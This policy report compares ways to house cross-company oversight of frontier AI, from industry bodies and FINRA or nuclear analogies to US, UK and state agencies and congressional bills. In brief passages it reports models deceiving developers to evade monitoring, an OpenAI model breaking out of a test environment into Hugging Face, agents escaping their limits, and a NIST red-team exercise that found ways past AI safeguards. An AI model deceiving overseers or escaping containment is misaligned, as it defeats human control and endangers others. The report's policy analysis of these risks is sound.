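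The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members have shared information covered by the agreement, including repositories of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. It also says the Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. These claims are plausible and the work would be useful, but the update, like the Forum's May brief, gives no figures or cases. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether all six members contribute or some mostly listen, or how long a warning takes to arrive. The Forum could publish the number of warnings, the typical delay and the share that led to a fix, without exposing anybody's weakness.

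Outsiders know most about the channel's use against copycat models, an effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that has little to do with faults in their own models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) calls the copying adversarial distillation, which breaks the companies' terms of service. A copier has to send a model a great many questions, but could spread them over many accounts at the three companies and look like an ordinary customer to each, so it makes sense for the companies to share information.

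Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) reports that the companies worry such imitations could threaten national security, while Chinese state media took the effort as a sign of American anxiety. The case suggests that the channel can carry operational information as well as policy papers. Copying fits the agreement's second category only on a broad reading of "unauthorised access". The members seem to have stretched the agreement, or read it broadly, when doing so protected their business. They could read it just as broadly when a model harms someone outside the Forum.

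### Hassabis's proposal and the FINRA model

The plan for a second body began in July 2026 with an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Industry would provide most of the funding. The body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, and developers would submit those models for testing up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

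Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would also work with developers on critical faults found after release, and it could coordinate a slowdown among them if the danger grew serious enough.

Demis Hassabis hoped to have his proposed AI watchdog running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger body, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

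Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. It is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for its members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and about 630,000 registered representatives, and members' fees fund it, according to Zhang (张), in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews changes to FINRA's rules. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong, so it can't resign to avoid a fine.

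FINRA has these powers but doesn't always use them. Kahn cites its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who said the fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but didn't use it in the first year, though the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it has some interest in finding FINRA lax, but leaving a new power unused for a year is a bad sign in any regulator.

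One protection is that FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this may not be enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest. It compares companies that pay for their own evaluation to the bond issuers who paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends using only neutral, non-industry money to define "safe" and "tested", and spending industry money on shared testing tools. This is a good division if someone can find neutral funding.

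The comparison with FINRA is weakest on the new body's main task, which would be testing each AI model before its release. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* points out that FINRA has little to do with vetting particular investments before they go on sale. FINRA examiners can compare a firm's records with written rules, but the Council's paper says there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and that certifying one at one moment fails if the system later changes. The paper adds that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

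### How the federal role fell away

*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House considered two industry-run models over the summer. One was the FINRA-style body. The other was a voluntary rating scheme like the Motion Picture Association's film ratings, which David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, favoured. Officials got as far as circulating a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

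Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Trump by phone in the week of 17 August that he opposed the FINRA-style body. According to one person briefed on the call, he did not ask Trump to change course, but wanted any appointees to share the president's preference for light regulation. In an essay that month, he argued that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. Hassabis had proposed about a month for testing.

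Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also worried about who would sit on the body, and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Trump did not agree to set it up. The objectors had interests of their own, because Meta and Musk's xAI compete with those three companies and Nvidia sells chips to developers who want to move fast. But the worry about power is serious, because whoever chooses the benchmarks decides which rivals have to submit their models. Others share it. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer with no stake in Meta's success, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

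### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without government oversight, as The Information reported on 24 September. Li's (李) Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of the plan. The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government acted further, so a federal role could still return. The planned Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should keep their existing promises, and certify independent auditors.

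The last of these jobs would fill a gap in the White House accord, which does not specify who qualifies as an external auditor. The Authority will probably come too late for the accord's December deadline, and companies that have already signed with an auditor may resist a standard their auditor would not meet.

The founders had not settled how the Authority would enforce its standards. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that reports of the plan do not set out its enforcement powers. FINRA's penalties work because a statute and the SEC back them. A private body could write penalties into its membership contract, but a developer facing an expensive one could leave, and if one of the three founders left, the Authority might collapse.

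The working group also had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI, the government unit that already tests frontier models, had enough resources, and wanted to add tests to its programme. Testing in-house would give the Authority its own evidence, but its examiners would be judging the products of the companies that pay them. Certifying outside testers would put some distance between the examiners and the companies, although the testers would still need the developers' permission to see unreleased models.

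Membership was undecided too. Li reports that the working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers, but that the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The companies most worried about a cartel would then face standards they had no part in writing. Hassabis's original proposal dealt with this better by putting open-source representatives on the board.

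There was no public sign by early December that the Authority had opened. Reports are easy to misread because some describe Hassabis's federal body and others the private one, and a few headlines make the private one sound finished, but their details are consistent. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with the other two companies. Nine days later, the working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, some of whom had not yet been approached, and hoped to open at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

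Critics of self-regulation doubt that a voluntary body would be enough even if it worked as planned. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wants a clear timetable for making them mandatory and independent audits of whether companies follow them. In October he was one of about 400 scientists who called for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems with hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another institution.

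### Nuclear power and its peer inspectors

American nuclear utilities had to build a body of this kind in 1979. On 28 March that year, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. The same type of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake before recovering. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island's operators in time.

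By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they kept separate from the associations that lobbied for them. INPO collects reports of faults from all the plants and circulates the lessons. About every two years it also sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team spends around two weeks watching people work, and INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the scores, but the industry's chief executives hear them at a private meeting, where a poor score is embarrassing. The utilities' mutual insurer requires plants to belong to INPO and charges higher premiums for poor scores.

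In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, Joseph Rees explains that the utilities put up with this because, after Three Mile Island, they believed another bad accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry. Emergency shutdowns and other serious events became much rarer in the two decades after the accident. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules and operators gained experience in the same years.

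INPO's failures are easier to interpret. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, it pressed managers for years to improve, but this had little effect until the regulator stepped in. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's leadership, and the chief executive soon left. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over several years, and neither INPO's teams nor the government's inspectors had caught it on their visits.

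### Offshore drilling and the oil lobby

The oil industry faced the same problem after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted 87 days. The national commission that investigated the disaster recommended a stronger federal safety regulator and an industry safety institute modeled partly on INPO. In its report, *Deep Water* (2011), the commission argued that the American Petroleum Institute (API) was the wrong place for such an institute. API wrote many of the industry's technical standards but was also the industry's main lobbyist, and the commission thought those standards had come to reflect what most companies would accept rather than best practice.

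Within months the industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety inside API anyway. The Center has its own governing board. It accredits the firms that audit companies' safety management systems, publishes guidance, and collects incident data from its members and releases it in aggregate. Placing the Center in an existing organisation probably helped it start quickly, but the Center lacks INPO's combination of regular peer inspections, scores that every chief executive hears, and an insurer that acts on those scores.

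US waters have had no comparable spill since 2010, but this is weak evidence for the choice. The government made safety management systems compulsory offshore soon after the disaster and later tightened its rules on well control. Disasters of that size are also so rare that a decade without one is little evidence of how well any safety body works. The case for keeping such a body away from a lobby therefore rests mainly on the commission's reasoning about incentives, and no measured difference in accidents supports it.

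| Body | Relation to lobbying | Pressure on a company that falls short | Government regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Separate non-profit that says it does not lobby; most board members work in policy | None published | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Separate body founded by three developers | Undecided | None in the current plan |
| FINRA | Separate non-profit | Fines, public labels and expulsion | SEC |
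| INPO | Separate from the nuclear lobby | Scores that chief executives and the insurer see | NRC |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Inside the main oil lobby | Mostly audits and shared data | Federal offshore regulators |

The Forum falls somewhere between INPO and the Center for Offshore Safety. Like API, it is legally a trade association. It doesn't lobby, but most of its board members do policy work for their employers. Replacing some of them with heads of security or safety research would be an easy improvement. The Authority could avoid the problem from the start by keeping its founders' policy staff off its board.

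Independence from lobbyists won't make an AI body as strong as INPO, though. Most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so a plant manager could explain a mistake to a colleague in another state without losing a customer. Frontier developers compete for the same customers. Oil companies are a closer comparison, since they also compete and guard their technology from each other. It is also unclear whether a serious accident at one AI developer would hurt the others. It could bring harsh laws on all of them, or it could send that developer's customers to a rival.

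An INPO inspector also knows what a well-run reactor looks like, whereas people inspecting a frontier developer might disagree about what good practice is. They would have to visit far more often than every two years, because the models change so quickly. It would also be hard to copy INPO's practice of borrowing experts from other companies, because a visiting engineer from Google would remember what she saw at OpenAI, a competitor.

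INPO's link with insurance may be the easiest part to imitate. An insurer could cover a developer's liabilities only if the developer belongs to a safety body and shares information about serious faults within a day. But this works only if the developer needs the insurance. BP largely insured itself before Deepwater Horizon, and the richest AI companies could do the same unless a law required them to buy cover.

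## Placement in government

A government office doesn't need fees from developers, and a legislature can give it the right to demand information from all of them. Its staff can hold security clearances, which let them read intelligence that an industry body normally can't access. But it answers to politicians, who have their own views on particular companies and on how fast AI should advance. How much those views affect its daily work depends partly on its host, the larger organisation that employs its staff and funds it.

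Governments have chosen four kinds of host so far. The US federal government put its testing centre in a standards institute, and the UK put its own in a ministry. California sends incident reports to an emergency agency, and from January 2027 New York will send them to a financial regulator.

| Host | Legal powers over developers | Distance from politicians | Hiring | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
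| Standards institute (CAISSI, formerly CAISI, in NIST) | None; works by voluntary agreement | Large on paper, small in 2026 | Federal rules; strong technical staff, no permanent head | Leads unclassified tests; relies on intelligence agencies for the rest |
| Ministry (UK AI Security Institute) | None of its own | Small, since a minister answers for it | Civil service, with extra pay for specialists | Close ties to the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies |
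| Emergency agency (Cal OES) | Receives compulsory reports; the attorney general enforces | The governor appoints its director | State civil service; duty officers and cyber analysts | Threat intelligence from state and federal partners |
| Financial regulator (New York's Department of Financial Services) | Receives compulsory reports and can write rules; the attorney general brings most cases | The governor appoints its head, with the state senate's consent | State civil service; examiners and lawyers | Companies' confidential records, few state secrets |

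The American and British bodies mainly test models, while the two state offices receive reports, so some of these differences come from their tasks rather than their placement in government.

### The American testing centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. NIST has worked on measurement and technical standards since 1901 and is not a regulator, so companies are used to sharing information with its engineers without fearing a fine. The institute could also start work without waiting for Congress, and by August 2024 it had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But no statute protected it, so the next administration could rename, redirect or close it.

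In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaunched the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, his department complained that regulation had gone too far "under the guise of national security". On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it remained part of NIST through both changes.

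Some of its official duties, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, suit a cross-company office. CAISSI is meant to be the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods. But it must also resist foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome to American technology. Its focus areas, as listed in a March 2026 presentation, included spreading AI through the US economy and supporting the adoption of American AI abroad (NIST, 2026). An office that promotes a product has some reason to play down the product's faults, as a developer's public affairs department does.

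The centre's staff are among the best AI specialists in Washington and include Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But neither the developers nor the rest of the government is legally required to listen to them, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### What happened to the centre in 2026

In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials blamed the administration's feud with that company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US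 AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to The Information, which cited a senior Commerce official.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement soon disappeared from its website, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*. People familiar with the matter later told reporters that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI security.

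Trump signed that order on 2 June. It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A week later, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect, though testing continued internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

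Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns as the centre's director, resigned in July after three months in the post, with no public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST has been acting director since. Such turnover in itself harms a cross-company office, because the director is the person a worried executive at a developer would call.

The centre did not stop publishing its research entirely, so the Associated Press went too far when it wrote in November that it had. On 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that a new Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release, and that its safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks. The centre has also kept issuing guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February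 2027 on its draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people carry out particular tasks. But the July assessment concerned a Chinese company's model, and it's hard to know whether officials would have released an equally critical report on an American one.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Eight days later, news emerged of a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November the arrangement sounded looser, as two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the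 US center for AI safety are reporting*.

### Is it better to be close to the White House?

The case for the October plan is that a testing centre is of little use if nobody with power hears its results. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models supports this. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, blocked the models with export controls. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before that model went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence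 on it. Some supporters also hope the White House would find more money for the centre.

Critics fear that political staff will alter or mute findings to please the industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and a senior Pentagon official to lead the Force fits a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Secrecy is a particular problem for cross-company work because if officials classify a finding about one company's model, engineers at other companies may be unable to read it, even if their models have the same fault.

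Closeness to the White House could also make developers less willing to share unreleased models, which they submit to the centre voluntarily. A company that is quarrelling with the White House, as Anthropic has been for much of 2026, may hesitate to submit a model if White House staff read the results.

So far the record favours the critics. The invitation to manage the centre jointly came in about April. After that, the centre took down an announcement, stopped most of its public assessments and lost a second director. It gained no visible say over Mythos and, by November, no increase in its regular budget. This evidence is not conclusive, because Cairncross could probably have imposed the same restrictions without a formal role at the centre. The Force is also only two months old and may yet give the centre a better hearing.

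Distance didn't reliably protect NIST's findings either. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a NIST exercise found 139 new ways to get past the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. NIST never published the report. People familiar with it said NIST held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former employee said releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. A statutory duty to publish within a fixed time, with exceptions for dangerous details, would probably protect findings better than keeping the three officials at NIST.

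### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute began close to the prime minister and later moved into an ordinary department. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June and reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. At the Bletchley Park summit in November it became the AI Safety Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

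A directorate is a division of a department and not a separate legal body. Its staff are civil servants, and a minister answers to Parliament for their work. Ministers could therefore set the institute up in months, without legislation, and a later minister could reorganise it just as quickly. The institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model, and like CAISSI it relies on agreements. (The EU's AI Office also sits inside a department, in its case one of the European Commission's.)

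The institute nevertheless seems to have more influence than its American counterpart. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's published account of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The interim director who took over in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Until September 2026 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

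These connections probably help, but there are other explanations. The institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre and several times the funding. Britain also has fewer large AI developers that its ministers might offend. Developers may find it easier to credit a foreign government's testers, whose findings are less likely to lead to an export ban.

Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. This taskforce, which is different from the 2023 body of a similar name, is in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Her appointment links the institute to the centre of government,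 but the link depends on one person, who has also taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The institute may also have lost some access to the prime minister, since the government had not yet chosen her successor as his adviser.

The ministry has its own conflict of interest. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised Leung both for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centres. If the institute found a serious fault in a company's model just before that company was due to build in one of those zones, the same department would have to weigh the warning against the investment. One official can still do both jobs well, and ministers may listen more to safety advice from someone they trust on growth.

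On 12 October the British government said it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems and examining stronger legal protections, while the institute evaluated the latest models, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. The announcement didn't settle which part of government would take charge during such an incident. A testing directorate isn't the obvious choice, because it normally works to release dates and an incident could begin at any time.

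### California's emergency agency

An emergency agency already has staff on duty at all hours. Cal OES runs a 24-hour state warning centre whose officers know how to reach hospitals, utilities and county officials, and its cybersecurity centre exchanges threat intelligence with other agencies. If an AI agent were interfering with a water system, these contacts would be more useful than a good benchmark.

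A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, instead gave the work to existing agencies, including the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Using Cal OES avoided the delay of creating a new body, but an agency known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes had to find people who could judge a report about a frontier model.

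Developers must report to Cal OES when one of their models deceives them to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no one is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Short accounts of the law tend to leave out this type of incident. It is the sort of early sign that other developers would most want to hear about.

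Other developers may not hear about a reported problem from Cal OES, because SB 53 doesn't list them among the bodies to which the office may forward reports. Before forwarding a report, officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. If two developers independently reported the same deceptive behaviour, Cal OES would be well placed to notice, but the law wouldn't require it to tell a third. A short amendment could let the office send out an anonymous technical warning.

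The attorney general handles enforcement and can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so Cal OES doesn't have to investigate a company whose help it may need immediately. But the attorney general can obtain the same reports Cal OES receives, so a developer's lawyers will draft every one with a lawsuit in mind.

Nobody outside government can yet judge how this is working. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the first yearly summary is not due until January 2027, so even the number of reports Cal OES received in 2026 is not yet public.

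SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply with SB 53 by following the federal rules. Some federal guidance already exists. In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, asked developers to coordinate with affected parties and notify the government when an agent escapes its limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that reports to CAISSI and an NSA centre are voluntary, which makes the document a poor substitute for a legal deadline.

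### New York's financial regulator

New York also considered using an emergency agency but chose a financial regulator instead. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the legislature did so in early 2026. The amended Act borrows much of its wording from SB 53 but creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies.

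| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | Cal OES | New office in DFS |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one happened |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
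| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Public record so far | None before the first yearly summary | None, because the duty has not begun |

In practice, New York's deadline will matter most, since a developer covered by both laws must report within three days. The shorter deadline helps DFS only if the first report can be rough. Three days after July's break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI might have known little more than that something had got out of its test environment. Even so, a brief notice of that would have been more useful to other companies than a polished account two weeks later.

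Since 2017, DFS's cybersecurity rules have also given financial companies 72 hours to report a serious intrusion, and the department can check whether they did. In 2020, DFS staff examining the mortgage lender Residential Mortgage Services found evidence of a breach that the company had failed to report the year before. The company settled for $1.5 million in 2021. An office that only waits for reports would probably have missed that breach.

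DFS won't automatically have the same power over AI developers as it has over banks. A bank needs its licence to do business and can't easily refuse an examiner, whereas the RAISE Act doesn't make developers licensed institutions. But the Act requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, and it lets DFS charge them for the cost of the new office. The office must publish a yearly report and can also write rules. Its rule-making power gives it more room to develop than Cal OES has, because it can clarify what a developer's report must contain without going back to the legislature.

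The department has regulated an unfamiliar technology before. In 2015 it introduced a special licence for cryptocurrency businesses, and several companies left New York, complaining of the cost. AI developers would find it harder to leave, since few would give up their customers in the state. But the episode suggests that a financial regulator's habits, such as long forms and detailed record-keeping, can suit a young industry badly. DFS also lacks the emergency agency's contacts with hospitals and utilities, so its new office would need outside help in an emergency.

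Both state offices could lose work to the federal government. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state laws on frontier AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that other states are still joining California and New York, and that Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. A June draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, could have overridden three states' laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The newer federal bills are more favorable to the states.

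### Where Congress might put a regulator

No federal law created a regulator for frontier AI in 2026, but by early December members of Congress and others had made several proposals for one, which would house it in different places.

| Proposal | Host | What the host could do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department, including CAISSI | Place evaluators inside developers; block a release; limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft from both parties |
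| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release | Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce Department | Set up evaluations by independent organisations; block dangerous models | Revision announced in November |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, under Commerce rules | Test models before release and require changes | House bill |
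| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Receive incident reports; order a slowdown or shutdown | House bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Set safeguards before advanced development could resume | Bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar |
| National AI Charter Act | New charter authority | License smaller AI companies; oversee compliance; manage testing | Published framework, not yet a bill |

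The bills that would place a regulator in Commerce have attracted the most attention. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals and consider SAFE the strongest. Under SAFE, government staff would test models, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations. SAFE would need to specify whom evaluators may tell if those working inside several developers found the same fault. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months, and a developer could release several generations of models in that time.

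Commerce is the natural choice because CAISSI is already there. But the department's main job is to promote economic growth, and some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or War Department for that reason. Energy has national laboratories and supercomputers, and its staff are used to handling nuclear secrets. A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The June draft would also have established the centre in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but it probably wouldn't have kept Burns in the job, since a secretary who appoints the director can usually remove them.

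The centre's duties keep growing. The office of Rep. Whitesides has published details of a bill that would have it monitor how well AI systems can develop their successors. Each task is sensible on its own, but the centre is small and has no permanent head, so it can take on only so many.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that also favours Commerce. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only that department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be imminent and very large, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Requiring a judge's approval would give some protection against a political vendetta, which matters to Anthropic after its difficult year with the White House. A company also has an obvious interest in limiting how many agencies can suspend its products.

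The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review AI models. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. An NSA analyst can compare a model's hacking ability with what foreign intelligence services are doing, which a civilian tester usually can't. But the agency is used to keeping weaknesses secret, sometimes so that it can exploit them, and a developer might wait a long time to learn what the NSA had found in a rival's model. The bill would give the agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed reviewer would approve models by default.

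The AI Kill Switch Act would place oversight in the Department of Homeland Security, the closest federal equivalent to Cal OES. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

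Building a new body would avoid the habits and conflicts of an existing department. *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (Kyler, 2026) describes the Sanders and Casar plan, which would pause advanced development until a Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safeguards. Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter authority would be modeled on the licensing of national banks and funded by charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress itself, which would involve politicians directly with individual companies. A new department would also need time to hire staff and find secure buildings before it could receive its first report.

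Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which improves the prospects of the stricter bills, though Trump could still veto them. The choice of host department may depend as much on how Congress divides work among its committees as on safety. The AI Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee, while the American AI Security Act went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying in November against a special panel on AI, to protect their jurisdictions. Committees like to oversee the agencies they create, so each has a reason to prefer a regulator in a department it already supervises.

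## Policy units given operational duties

Most of these proposals would give urgent casework to departments that now spend their time on other things. Governments and companies have done this before, and four cases are documented well enough to compare. Two are the EU AI Office, which gained enforcement powers in August 2026, and the responsible-AI teams of technology companies. The other two are older US federal bodies, one for health emergencies and one for cybersecurity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined both. All four did some practical work from the start, but much of their job was advice and coordination until they were asked to take on more practical work.

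### The EU AI Office

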